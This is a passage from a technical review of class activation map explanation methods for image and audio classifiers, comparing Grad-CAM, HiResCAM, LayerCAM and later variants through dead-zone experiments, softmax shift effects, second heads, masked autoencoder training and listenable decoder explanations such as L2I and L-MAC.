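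So the less faithful method gave the more plausible maps. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with an object should never count as evidence that an explanation is correct, because a network may identify a train from its tracks. Grad-CAM's errors can also make a sound classifier appear to rely on the wrong regions. In their chest scan examples, Grad-CAM suggested that a network had used the heart and the body wall to detect lung problems, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

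### A network that cannot use part of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built networks that could not use the lower part of an image, so any highlighting there had to be wrong.

They began with a theorem about a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with *V* filters, followed by a rectifier, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each block of cells) and one linear layer. They set to zero all the linear weights connected to the lower half of the pooled feature maps. They drew the filters and the remaining weights at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If *V* is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at location (*i*, *j*) satisfies

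$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(i,j)\big] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \, \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \; \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert m_{ij} \rVert$$

Here *h* × *w* is the size of the feature maps before pooling, *h′* × *w′* is their size afterwards, and $\lVert m_{ij} \rVert$ measures the overall brightness of the image patch that the filters cover at that location. The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, and it does not depend on whether the network can use that location.

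The theorem is weaker than it may sound. The expected value is positive only because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Before that step, each cell is as likely to be negative as positive, since the random weights are symmetric around zero. About half of these random networks would therefore produce a map with a positive value at a given location that the network cannot use, while HiResCAM's value there would always be zero.

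Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that the theorem applies to networks before training. They defend the single linear layer on the grounds that it has been the dominant design since ResNet. However, the theorem depends on that layer having separate weights for separate locations. A ResNet averages its feature maps before the linear layer, which removes the fault.

To see whether the problem persists after training, they modified VGG-16, an image network that ends in several fully connected layers. They permanently cut the connections from the lowest nine of the 14 rows in its last feature maps. Cells in the upper rows still receive some information from further down the image, so the "dead zone" that the network could not use at all was only the bottom 54 of 224 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the image. After training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network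 had the right class among its top five guesses 87.0 per cent of the time, against 90.4 per cent for an uncut version.

They then made two test sets of 100 images. Each image has one animal in the dead zone and another of the same kind above it. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. This left a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to produce pictures of one animal stacked on another.

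They scored each map by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values in the dead zone, then dividing by the same quantity for the whole map. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 per cent on STACK-MIX and 21.6 per cent on STACK-GEN. A score of 22.7 per cent means that about 5 per cent of the map's total squared brightness lies in the dead zone, and a uniformly bright map would score 49 per cent. The leak is modest on average, but it varied a lot between images. Interpolation can't explain the leak, because the cells that the network could use end well above the dead zone.

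HiResCAM scored zero on both sets. Draelos and Carin's proof does not cover this network, but a cell with no connection to the output has a zero gradient in any network. However, HiResCAM's maps were always blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, although the network could use more than half of that area. Information from there reached the output through cells higher up, and HiResCAM assigned it to the position of those cells.

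### Other ways to choose the weights

Several other methods change how Grad-CAM sets its weights without giving each location its own weight. Grad-CAM++ was designed for images with several objects of the same class. It takes a weighted average of only the positive gradients, using second and third derivatives to decide how much each location counts. The result is still one weight per channel. In the bittern example that weight is positive, so the insect remains three times as bright as the boom.

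Score-CAM weights feature maps without using gradients. It stretches each map to the size of the input, uses it as a mask, and runs the network on the masked input to get the class's score. Channels whose masks give higher scores receive larger weights. This measures the effect of each mask directly, but it needs one forward pass per channel, and CNN14 has 2,048 channels in its last feature maps. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, reports that Score-CAM takes over 32 hours on 50,000 photographs with one common network, while Grad-CAM takes 30 minutes. Score-CAM's masks would also be a problem on a logarithmic spectrogram, where zero does not mean silence.

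Opti-CAM searches for the combination of channel weights whose mask gives the class the highest score. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tuned Opti-CAM to achieve a low average drop, but it still had one of the highest scores in the dead zone. This is possible because a mask can keep an unusable region without affecting the class score.

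LayerCAM gives each location its own weight. It works like HiResCAM but first sets negative gradients to zero. In the bittern example, its map is (4, 0), which correctly marks the boom. However, it discards the evidence against the class before adding up the channels. If one channel adds 4 to the score at some location and another subtracts 6, HiResCAM gives −2 and LayerCAM gives 4, so LayerCAM can highlight a sound that lowered the score overall. Cai therefore argues that a method should remove negative values only after adding up the channels.

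| Method | Source of the weights | Computation per input | Brightest cell in the bittern example | Dead-zone score, STACK-MIX / STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient of each channel | one forward and one backward pass | insect | 22.7 / 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | weighted average of positive gradients | one forward and one backward pass | insect | 28.8 / 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | class score when the channel masks the input | one forward pass per channel | insect | 19.9 / 18.5 |
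| Opti-CAM | search for the best mask | one forward and one backward pass per step | insect | 32.7 / 32.0 |
| LayerCAM | positive gradient at each location | one forward and one backward pass | boom | not tested |
| HiResCAM | gradient at each location | one forward and one backward pass | boom | 0 / 0 |

Score-CAM's result shows that gradients as such do not cause the fault. Even a method that measured each channel's importance perfectly would spread that importance over the whole feature map in proportion to the activations. Like HiResCAM, LayerCAM should avoid the dead zone because its weights there would be zero, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues left testing this to future work.

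### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Cai gives a theoretical reason to prefer HiResCAM and a practical reason to keep averaging. In the theoretical argument, Cai treats the locations in the feature maps as players who produce the score together. A location's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it raises the score, over every order in which the locations could be added. Computing this exactly is impractical for more than a few locations, because the number of combinations doubles with each one. But if the score were a linear function of the activations, each location's Shapley value would equal its HiResCAM value.

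Cai's correction for curved functions subtracts half of a term based on second derivatives. For example, suppose the score is the product of two activations, so the network responds only when two sounds occur together. If both activations are 1, the score and both gradients are also 1. HiResCAM then assigns 1 to each sound, and the map adds up to 2. The correction halves both values so that they add up to the score.

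ShapleyCAM, the paper's main method, then averages the corrected weights over each feature map, which reintroduces the original fault. A variant, ShapleyCAM-H, keeps the weights separate. Cai defends averaging on the grounds that gradients can be noisy or vanish, while the activations reliably preserve the layout of the input.

The masking scores give this defence some support. Cai tested the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. VGG-16 is the most relevant network because its fully connected layers can treat locations differently.

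| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| Images on which confidence rose (higher is better) | 30.0% | 27.7% |
| Drop when the marked part is removed (higher is better) | 38.7 | 35.7 |
| Average brightness of the map | 30.1 | 27.9 |

Grad-CAM did better on all three masking scores, but its maps were also brighter on average. When used as a mask, a brighter map keeps more of the photograph if it selects the explanation and removes more if it deletes it, so brightness alone could account for some of the advantage. Cai also warns that these scores can be misleading.

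The curvature correction made almost no difference on this network, where ShapleyCAM's average drop was also 22.7. This is probably because a network of linear layers and rectifiers is piecewise linear, so nearly all the curvature comes from the final softmax.

Cai also addresses the gap between class scores and probabilities. Let $E_c$ be the Grad-CAM map for the score of class *c*, with negative values kept. If one takes gradients of the softmax probability instead, the map becomes

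$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{j \neq c} p_j \,(E_c - E_j)$$

This compares the map for the predicted class with the maps for all the others, so noise that raises every score equally cancels out. However, the map shrinks towards zero when the network is nearly certain. In one of Cai's examples, an image network classified a photograph of an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the map failed to mark the animal. Cai therefore takes gradients of the class score plus the logarithm of the probability. CNN14 would not benefit from this comparison with other classes, because its sigmoids compute each probability from a single score.

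Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, argue much as Draelos and Carin do that most methods ignore where in a feature map the gradients are strong. Their method, ADAPT-CAM, scores each channel using the gradients at each location, second derivatives and local contrast, then multiplies the channel's whole feature map by that score. In the bittern example, the insect would therefore still be three times as bright as the boom in any map ADAPT-CAM produced. He, Pan and Yao (2025), in *CF-CAM*, group similar channels and smooth their gradients to reduce noise, but then average the smoothed gradients over each feature map.

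Sahar and colleagues report large gains on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, where the average drop was 19.1 per cent for ADAPT-CAM and 54.1 for Grad-CAM. They did not compare ADAPT-CAM with HiResCAM. Cai measured 16.9 for ordinary Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 on the full set, also at the last convolutional layer, which is better than ADAPT-CAM's figure. The two Grad-CAM results probably differ because of details of the set-up, such as how each study masks the images, and the difference is about as large as the gain that Sahar and colleagues attribute to their method. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on such methods and found that researchers across the field often measure faithfulness with different protocols.

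### When height means pitch

Draelos and Carin's proof concerns feature maps, so it applies to spectrograms as well as photographs. But the measurements of HiResCAM, the dead zone, and the 2025 and 2026 repairs were all made on images. On audio, *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) compared Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and LayerCAM, and found that only LayerCAM could locate a target speaker among several. The comparison did not include HiResCAM.

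The fault could be worse on spectrograms. A dog is still a dog whether it is at the top or bottom of a photograph, but a sound pattern that moves up a spectrogram has a higher pitch and may come from a different source, as with the bittern and the insect. A classifier therefore has good reason to treat the same pattern as evidence for a class at one frequency and against it at another. If its final layer does this with separate weights for each frequency, Grad-CAM will average the positive and negative weights.

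How much this affects an audio classifier depends on its final layers. Perch 2.0's linear classifier works on averages of whole feature maps, as does the fake-speech detector that Taylor and colleagues studied. Such networks have to represent pitch in the channels, for instance with one for low tones and another for high tones. At the last layer, the gradients within each channel are equal, so Grad-CAM is as exact as HiResCAM.

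CNN14 falls in between because it adds each feature map's maximum to its average. In the earlier toy example, a channel with activations (3, 1) contributed 4.5 from the first frame and 0.5 from the second. HiResCAM reproduces those contributions, while Grad-CAM gives 3 and 1. The gradients within each channel all have the same sign, so Grad-CAM gets only the proportions wrong there, but a cell's total across channels can still have the wrong sign.

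The first of Wu and Lee's two networks for recognising places ended in fully connected layers, so it was fully exposed to the fault. Its Grad-CAM map was faint over the birdsong, but it could have been faint even if the network relied on the birds. If the network counted tones at some pitches as evidence for "residential area" and tones at other pitches as evidence against it, the average gradient could have been close to zero. A HiResCAM map of the same recording could help show whether the network did this.

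Harmonics create a similar risk, because a channel that detects them will be active on every harmonic of a note. If a classifier uses only the upper harmonics, Grad-CAM may still highlight the whole series, with the loudest brightest. Moroşanu and colleagues took their Grad-CAM maps from an internal layer of their detector, so the harmonics highlighted for the AI-generated clip may include some that did not raise its score.

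HiResCAM would correct the weights but not show exactly which frequencies mattered. In the masked image network, it assigned information from the middle of the picture to cells near the top. The same could happen with frequency in CNN14, because every cell in its last feature maps can draw on all 64 mel bands.

Researchers could measure these errors by repeating the dead-zone experiment on sound. They would cut the connections from the highest frequency rows, train the classifier, and test it on recordings with one call in the usable range and another above it. CNN14 would not suit this test because its lower row would still give it access to every pitch.

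## Building the activation map into the classifier

The original class activation map is exact only for networks with particular final layers, and HiResCAM's proof also covers only certain designs. On other networks, a user can't tell from the map how much to trust it. Some researchers conclude that the classifier or its training should change, because any explanation added afterwards will be a guess about a network that wasn't designed to be explained.

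The change to the classifier can be large. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) studied a network that rates the emotions in film music. It first estimates seven musical qualities, such as dissonance and rhythmic complexity, which it learned from musicians' ratings. A linear layer then turns these estimates into eight emotion ratings, so a user can calculate exactly how much the dissonance estimate added to the fear rating. But the user still can't see which sounds raised the dissonance estimate, because an ordinary convolutional network produces it. Hoedt and her co-authors found that tiny input changes chosen to mislead the network did much less damage to it than to a conventional version. This robustness is useful in a classifier, but it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

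### Evidence by frame in a fake-speech detector

*Interpretable Temporal Class Activation Representation for Audio Spoofing Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a fake-speech detector with a class activation map over time built into it. The detector sorts four-second recordings into genuine speech, text-to-speech and voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. A pretrained speech network, wav2vec 2.0, produces 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds, and two further layers compress these to 128 channels. The detector then adds one extra row that summarises the whole recording.

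Write $F_k(t)$ for the value of channel *k* in row *t*. For each class *c*, the detector first computes one number per channel by summing over the rows with learned weights $w^c(t)$:

$$a_k^c = \sum_t w^c(t)\, F_k(t)$$

A first classifier turns these numbers into a score $z_c$ for each class. The detector also converts them into channel weights that are positive and sum to one, using a learned constant *g*:

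$$m_k^c = \frac{e^{\,g\,a_k^c}}{\sum_j e^{\,g\,a_j^c}}$$

The evidence for the class in each row combines the two:

$$E_c(t) = z_c \sum_k m_k^c\, F_k(t)$$

This is a class activation map with a time axis but no frequency axis, and its weights depend on the recording. The detector averages the map over the frames and passes this average and the summary row, kept separate, to a second classifier, which computes new class scores. Altering the map would therefore change those scores, whereas deleting a Grad-CAM heatmap has no effect on a network's output.

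The map is still only part of the computation. It leaves out the second classifier's weights, so a frame that is bright for "genuine" could lower the final "genuine" score. The summary row affects the decision but doesn't belong to any one moment. And wav2vec 2.0, like WavLM, mixes surrounding speech into each frame.

Building the map into the classifier did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On recordings from 13 kinds of attack that were absent from the training data, the detector's equal error rate was 0.51 per cent. This is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes at the same rate as it rejects genuine recordings. The best earlier single system that Li and Zhang list had a rate of 0.64 per cent.

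| Version of the detector | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.51% |
| Without the first classifier's training loss | 0.61% |
| Without the summary row | 1.12% |
| Trained on two labels (genuine, fake) instead of three | 4.26% |

The extra label made the biggest difference. Li and Zhang did not test a version without the map, so we don't know whether the map helped or hurt.

Li and Zhang checked the explanations by plotting the map for selected recordings. In three of the attacks, voice conversion had been applied to a synthetic voice, and the map marked these recordings as text-to-speech. They took this as a sign that the detector had recognised the synthetic source. That is plausible, but it concerns which class the detector favoured and doesn't show whether the brightest frames drove the decision. They could have tested this by deleting those frames and running the detector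 again. They leave partly faked recordings, where the position of the fake segment is known, to future work.

### A constant that softmax cancels

A more general problem affects any map drawn from a single class score in a softmax classifier. Adding the same constant δ to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{S_c+\delta}}{\sum_j e^{S_j+\delta}} = \frac{e^{\delta}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{\delta}\sum_j e^{S_j}} = p_c$$

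Oh and Noh (2025) show in *Beyond Softmax* that a class's map can change without changing the predicted probabilities. If the network ends in average pooling and a linear layer, adding δ to channel *k*'s weight for every class raises all the class scores by δ times the channel's average, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. But every class's map gains $\delta A_k(t,f)$, which can be large wherever that channel is active.

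We can illustrate this with the toy network, which has channels (3, 1) and (0, 2). The original class has weights 2 and −1, and we add a competing class with weights 0 and 1.

| Change to both classes | Class weights | Rival weights | Probability of the class | Map for the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, −1 | 0, 1 | 88% | (6, 0) |
| Add 3 to the second channel's weights | 2, 2 | 0, 4 | 88% | (6, 6) |
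| Subtract 4 from the first channel's weights | −2, −1 | −4, 1 | 88% | (−6, −4) |

The three networks give the same probabilities for every input, but their maps differ. The first map marks only the first frame, the second marks both frames equally, and the third would be blank once the software removed negative values.

In *How to Probe* (2025), Gairola, Böhle and colleagues demonstrated the effect on photographs with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the class score backwards through the network. They arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive evidence for a class fell on the right photograph. Two final layers that always gave identical probabilities scored 65.7 and 11.9 per cent. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes how to exploit the same freedom deliberately, by altering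 a network so that Grad-CAM highlights the upper left corner of a picture for any class while the probabilities stay the same.

Accidental shifts are probably smaller than these. Under plain gradient descent, the softmax loss changes a channel's weights by amounts that sum to zero over the classes, so their average stays the same. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls that average towards zero.

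### A second head with yes-or-no labels

To fix this, Oh and Noh add a second set of final layers, or head, to the trained network. The new head has the same design as the original but starts with new weights. They freeze the rest of the network, including the original head, and train only the new one. It uses a sigmoid for each class to predict separately whether that class is present. Training therefore limits the constant that can be added to the scores. For example, adding 2 to a score of 0 would raise the sigmoid's output from 50 to 88 per cent, which would increase the training loss for every class that was absent.

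With 1,000 classes, each photograph is a "yes" for one class and a "no" for 999, so they give the "yes" 999 times as much weight as each "no". When the network is in use, the original head chooses the class and the new head supplies the map for it. They set the new head's negative channel weights to zero before drawing the map. On ImageNet, adding the new head lengthened training by 5 to 21 per cent and the time to classify and explain one photograph by 14 to 19 per cent.

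Oh and Noh tested five kinds of activation map on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models, using two networks. The average drop, which is the confidence lost when only the marked part of the image remains, fell in 17 of 20 comparisons. It rose most for the original class activation map on cars with VGG-16, from 31.5 to 43.6 per cent.

The new head and the removal of negative weights could each have produced the gains, but the ResNet-50 results let us separate the two. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps, so LayerCAM at that layer is the same as Grad-CAM with the negative channel weights removed. The LayerCAM results for the original head therefore show the effect of removing negative weights alone.

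| ResNet-50, average drop (lower is better) | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Original head, Grad-CAM | 46.4 | 29.5 |
| Original head, negative weights removed | 43.7 | 22.6 |
| New head, negative weights removed | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the new head. But in ImageNet photographs, the original class activation map on ResNet-50 located 60.8 per cent of objects correctly with the original head and only 50.2 per cent with the new one. The new head did better, at 62.7 per cent, only after its negative weights were removed. Locating objects is mainly a test of plausibility, but this result weakens the claim that the signs of the new head's weights are more meaningful.

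### Whose decision does the map explain?

The two heads use the same feature maps, so the second head's map can show where those feature maps contain information about a class. But the first head makes the decision, and it may use different information. Suppose the first head recognises bitterns mainly by the wind in the reeds, while the second relies on the booming call. For a recording with both sounds, both heads predict "bittern" and the map marks the call. The user would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the call.

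The average drop could help settle this if it measured the first head's confidence. Oh and Noh describe it only as a change in the target class's score and don't specify which head produces that score. If the second head does, their results show that the second head's maps explain that head's own output, which is a much weaker claim.

One solution is to let the yes-or-no head make the decision as well, so that the map and the decision come from the same head. Gairola and colleagues trained single linear layers on frozen image networks, some with softmax and some with separate yes-or-no labels. For a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs, accuracy was 75.5 per cent with softmax and 75.6 per cent with yes-or-no labels, while Grad-CAM's score on the photograph grid rose from 16 to 42 per cent. The two layers are different classifiers, so their maps may differ partly because they use different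 evidence.

Another solution keeps the original head and compares two of its classes. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) proposes ContrastiveCAMs, which subtract one class's HiResCAM map from another's. In the toy example, this gives (6, −2) for all three versions of the network. The average is 2, which is the difference between the two class scores. The map explains why the network preferred one class to another, so it can change when the user picks a different class for comparison. Taking gradients of the softmax probability, as in Cai's formula, compares the class with all the others at once. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented a method of this kind and also concluded that it ties the explanation more closely to the prediction.

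CNN14 doesn't need a second head for this, because it already has a separate sigmoid for each class. If the fake-speech detector that Taylor and colleagues studied applies a softmax to its scores for "genuine" and "fake", a channel that responds to the boundaries between sounds could brighten both maps without affecting the result. Subtracting one map from the other would remove that common part.

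### Training a detector to fill in missing sound

*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) changes how a network learns. The network detects the unusual sounds an industrial wood planer makes when a board breaks, gets stuck or is unevenly thick. It is an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input. Because it trains only on normal recordings, it should reproduce abnormal sound badly, so the average squared error is used as the anomaly score.

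An autoencoder can undermine this by learning to copy whatever it receives, including the sound of a breaking board. To discourage copying, they hid a random 30 per cent of each mel spectrogram in blocks of four by four cells. They then computed the training loss only on the hidden cells:

$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_{t,f} M(t,f)} \sum_{t,f} M(t,f)\,\big(X(t,f) - \hat{X}(t,f)\big)^2$$

Here *M* is 1 on hidden cells and 0 elsewhere, *X* is the original spectrogram and $\hat{X}$ is the reconstruction. During training, the network has to infer the missing sound from its surroundings. In use, it receives the whole spectrogram.

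They compared six ways of explaining the anomaly score. The simplest, the error map, shows the squared error in each cell. Its average is exactly the anomaly score, much as the average of the original class activation map gives the class score. But a large error only shows where the reconstruction failed, and the sound that caused the failure could be elsewhere. Four of the other methods use gradients of the error with respect to the input, and the sixth is Grad-CAM.

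Setting the marked sound to zero would be a poor test of these explanations, because sudden silence is also abnormal for a running planer. Elrashid and colleagues instead replaced it with the network's own reconstruction, which should resemble normal sound. If $X_1$ is the original spectrogram and *M* now marks the explanation, the altered spectrogram and the faithfulness score are

$$X_2 = M \odot \hat{X}_1 + (1-M)\odot X_1, \qquad \text{FF} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{error}(X_2)}{\text{error}(X_1)}\right)$$

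The network reconstructs $X_2$ again to compute the new error. If the error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the score is 0.75. If it doesn't fall, the score is 0.

They report that masked training gave higher faithfulness scores for every method at every threshold. Overall, the error map did best and Grad-CAM did worst. They also compared the explanations with the timing of audible faults that experts had marked in 46 recordings. They measured agreement with the F-score, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms.

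| | Ordinary training | Masked training |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUC), mean of five runs | 0.885 ± 0.032 | 0.864 ± 0.048 |
| Best F-score | 0.55 (error map) | 0.63 (saliency map) |

AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random abnormal recording above a random normal one. Detection drops slightly, but the drop is well within the variation between runs. The F-scores measure plausibility, and each is the best score from many combinations of method and threshold on the same 46 recordings.

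The faithfulness score also depends on how closely each network's reconstruction matches the original sound. If the ordinary autoencoder copies the sound of a breaking board almost perfectly, replacing that sound with its reconstruction changes very little, and the score is low even if the explanation marked exactly the right moment. Masked training could therefore raise the score just by making the replacements sound more normal. Using the same replacement sound for both networks would show whether the explanations themselves had improved.

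One version of the test also replaced marked seconds only if they overlapped with the experts' annotations, so an explanation that correctly showed the network's reliance on some other sound would get no credit for it. The other version replaced marked frames regardless of the annotations, so it measures faithfulness better.

### When the classifier is already in use

The main objection to all these methods is that people often need an explanation of a classifier that is already running. If a farm's monitoring system raised a false alarm last week, a retrained system with better explanations can't show why the original one did so. Li and Zhang adjusted all 300 million parameters of their speech network during training, and masked training also produces a new detector. Anyone who adopts either method would have to test the new system's accuracy again.

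Gairola and colleagues offer a partial reply. Many classifiers consist of a large pretrained network and a small head, and retraining the head usually takes much less compute than retraining the whole network. An operator with access to the network and some labelled recordings could replace only the head, check that accuracy has not dropped, and get better maps for future decisions.

However, a yes-or-no head may not improve Grad-CAM's maps for the networks that many audio researchers now use. Gairola and colleagues found no consistent improvement when the head was added to a conventional image network trained without labels. Wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM were also trained without labels, and none of these studies tested whether a yes-or-no head improves maps for them.

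To explain past decisions, the operator has to use the original weights. ContrastiveCAMs can remove the arbitrary constant without retraining, but they keep HiResCAM's other limits.

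## Training a second network to find the sound that mattered

Another way to explain a classifier already in use is to train a second network, called a decoder, without changing the classifier. The decoder takes the classifier's feature maps as input and outputs, as audio, the part of the recording that is supposed to have driven the decision. Researchers who favour this approach think heatmaps suit photographs much better than sound.

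*Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home monitoring system that reports an alarm while a dog and a crying baby can also be heard. Most owners would learn little from highlighted patches on a spectrogram, but they would recognise the alarm if they heard it without the other sounds. If the classifier used only the start of each beep, though, a faithful explanation should contain only those starts rather than a clean recording of the whole alarm.

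*Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) supports the complaint about heatmaps. They applied six gradient methods to a detector that was right about 81 per cent of the time on recordings of 100 speakers. When they kept only the marked parts, the detector's confidence rose on 65 to 79 per cent of recordings, depending on the method. But the maps mostly highlighted high frequencies, differed from method to method and were hard to interpret. They judged this from example maps and report no test with clinicians. They suggest trying listenable explanations instead, but did not try a decoder.

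### Listen-to-Interpret and its dictionary of sounds

Parekh and colleagues' method, Listen-to-Interpret (L2I), describes each recording as a mixture of spectral patterns. It finds the patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a spectrogram *X* by the product of two grids without negative values:

$$X \approx WH$$

Each column of *W* is a pattern, such as the spectrum of a hum, and the matching row of *H* gives the strength of that pattern in each frame. Because neither matrix has negative entries, the patterns can only be added together, so they tend to correspond to parts of the sound.

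Suppose a spectrogram has three frequency rows. A fan has the pattern (2, 1, 0), from low to high, and an alarm has the pattern (0, 1, 3). In a frame where both have strength 1, the spectrogram is (2, 2, 3). To extract the alarm, L2I multiplies each cell by the alarm's share of that cell's total, which is 0 in the low row, 1/2 in the middle and 1 in the high. It then converts the result back to audio using the phases of the original recording.

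Parekh and colleagues learned a dictionary of 100 patterns from ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes, and then kept it fixed. The decoder takes the outputs of the classifier's last three convolutional blocks and computes the strengths *H*. A small extra network pools each pattern's strength over time and applies one linear layer to imitate the classifier's output. The training loss is

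$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fid}} + \alpha \lVert X - WH \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert H \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises differences between the imitation and the classifier's output. The second makes the patterns add up to the recording, and the third keeps most strengths near zero.

To explain class *c*, L2I multiplies each pattern's pooled strength $z_k$ by its weight $\theta_{c,k}$ in the linear layer and divides by the largest such product:

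$$r_k = \frac{\theta_{c,k}\, z_k}{\max_l |\theta_{c,l}\, z_l|}$$

The explanation contains the patterns whose relevance $r_k$ exceeds a threshold. The calculation resembles that of the original class activation map, with sound patterns in place of feature maps, but the products add up to the imitation's score rather than the classifier's. As with Oh and Noh's second head, the result may explain a different decision from the one the user asked about. On ESC-50, the imitation's top class matched the classifier's on 65.7 per cent of clips.

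Parekh and colleagues also tested the explanations on the classifier itself. At the lowest threshold, which selects the most patterns, removing the selected patterns lowered the classifier's confidence by a median of 0.113, while removing the same number of random patterns lowered it by less than 0.0001. At the highest threshold, the median drop from removing the selected patterns was 0.002. The selected patterns mattered more than random ones, but even at the lowest threshold, removing them lowered confidence by less than about 11 percentage points on half the clips.

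The dictionary limits what L2I can isolate. On street recordings from New York, the explanations for dogs, music and alert signals suppressed most of the background, but those for engines and power saws varied in quality because these sounds resemble the background noise. Explanations for human voices contained some other sounds. Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues point out that a small set of fixed patterns represents voices poorly because the spectra of voices change continuously (*AnomSep*, 2026). *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) keeps the dictionary and extends the approach to a classifier that is interpretable by design.

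### How L-MAC makes a mask

Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers (L-MAC), published in 2024, trains a decoder to output a mask, and the classifier itself processes the masked sound during training. This method doesn't need a dictionary or an imitation of the classifier.

L-MAC first computes the ordinary spectrogram *X* and sets the phases aside. It converts *X* to the classifier's usual input, here a mel spectrogram, and runs the classifier to get a predicted class *y*. The decoder receives the feature maps of the classifier's four deepest layers. It enlarges the smallest grid step by step with transposed convolutions, which are learned filters that increase a grid's size, and combines it with the finer feature maps. It outputs a mask *M* with a value for every cell of *X*. Multiplying *X* by *M* and inverting the result with the original phases gives the audio explanation.

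The mask is much finer than a Grad-CAM heatmap, but the decoder has to infer some of that detail. If its inputs are the pooled outputs of CNN14's four deepest blocks, the finest grid it receives has cells eight frames long and eight mel bands high. The channels can carry information about what happens inside a cell, which the decoder can learn to use. But the decoder can also learn what a dog's bark usually looks like and draw that shape wherever the classifier detected a dog, so a sharp outline doesn't prove that the classifier used sound with exactly that outline.

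Paissan and colleagues freeze the classifier and train only the decoder. They need no human labels for this step, because *y* is the class the classifier predicted, even if that prediction is wrong.

### What each term of the loss does

The training loss uses the same two confidences as the masking scores, *k* for the kept part, $M \odot X$, and *r* for the removed part, $(1-M) \odot X$, both for the predicted class *y*:

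$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_{\text{in}} \log k \;+\; \lambda_{\text{out}} \log r \;+\; \lambda_s \lVert M \rVert_1$$

The three λ values set the importance of each term.

The term with *k* is small when the classifier predicts the same class with high confidence from the kept part alone. Minimizing this term tends to expand the mask over sound that supports the class. It can also shrink the mask over sounds that support other classes, because removing them can raise *k*.

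The term with *r* is small when the removed part no longer produces the class. Paissan and colleagues write that this term encourages smaller masks, but their formula implies the opposite for sound that supports the class. *r* is as high as it can normally be when the mask is empty, because the removed part is then the whole recording, and low when the mask keeps everything, because the removed part is then silent. The term therefore makes the mask grow until it covers all the evidence for the class, including redundant evidence.

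The last term adds up the mask's values and pushes every cell towards zero. Without it, a mask that keeps everything could have the lowest loss. In a made-up example, a dog barks over traffic, and the bark fills a fifth of the cells. The classifier has 50 classes. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.80 on the full clip and gives every class 0.02 on silence. Both $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ are 1, and the size penalty is twice the mask's average value.

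| Mask | *k* | *r* | Loss before the size term | Size term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps nothing | 0.02 | 0.80 | 3.69 | 0 | 3.69 |
| Keeps everything | 0.80 | 0.02 | −3.69 | 2.0 | −1.69 |
| Keeps the bark | 0.95 | 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.4 | −2.54 |

Training lowers the total, so it favours the mask that keeps the bark. If the size term were a quarter as strong, training would favour the mask that keeps everything. The person who sets the λ values therefore partly determines how large L-MAC's explanations are.

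### Fine-tuning for better audio

A mask that contains just enough sound to convince the classifier can sound thin and broken. Paissan and colleagues therefore offer an optional second stage of training, which adds a term that penalises the difference between the masked spectrogram and a target:

$$\lambda_g \lVert M \odot X - X_{\text{target}} \rVert$$

The target is the recording itself or, if noise was added during training, the clean recording. The new term expands the mask until it covers all of the clean sound. It applies only to clips where the first-stage mask already closely resembles the target's outline, to avoid pulling other masks away from what the classifier used.

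This term teaches the decoder to separate the named sound from the noise, which is a different task from explaining the classifier. If the classifier used only the start of each bark, the term would push the decoder to include the rest of the bark. The explanations accordingly scored worse on mixtures of two clips. Confidence rose with 60.63 per cent of the original explanations, but with only 50.75, 37.62 and 28.88 per cent of the fine-tuned ones when $\lambda_g$ was 4, 16 and 32. These percentages fell less, to 52.87, 45.87 and 38.50, when the term required a closer resemblance before it was applied. Listeners rated the fine-tuned explanations slightly higher than the originals.

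### The ESC-50 results from 2024

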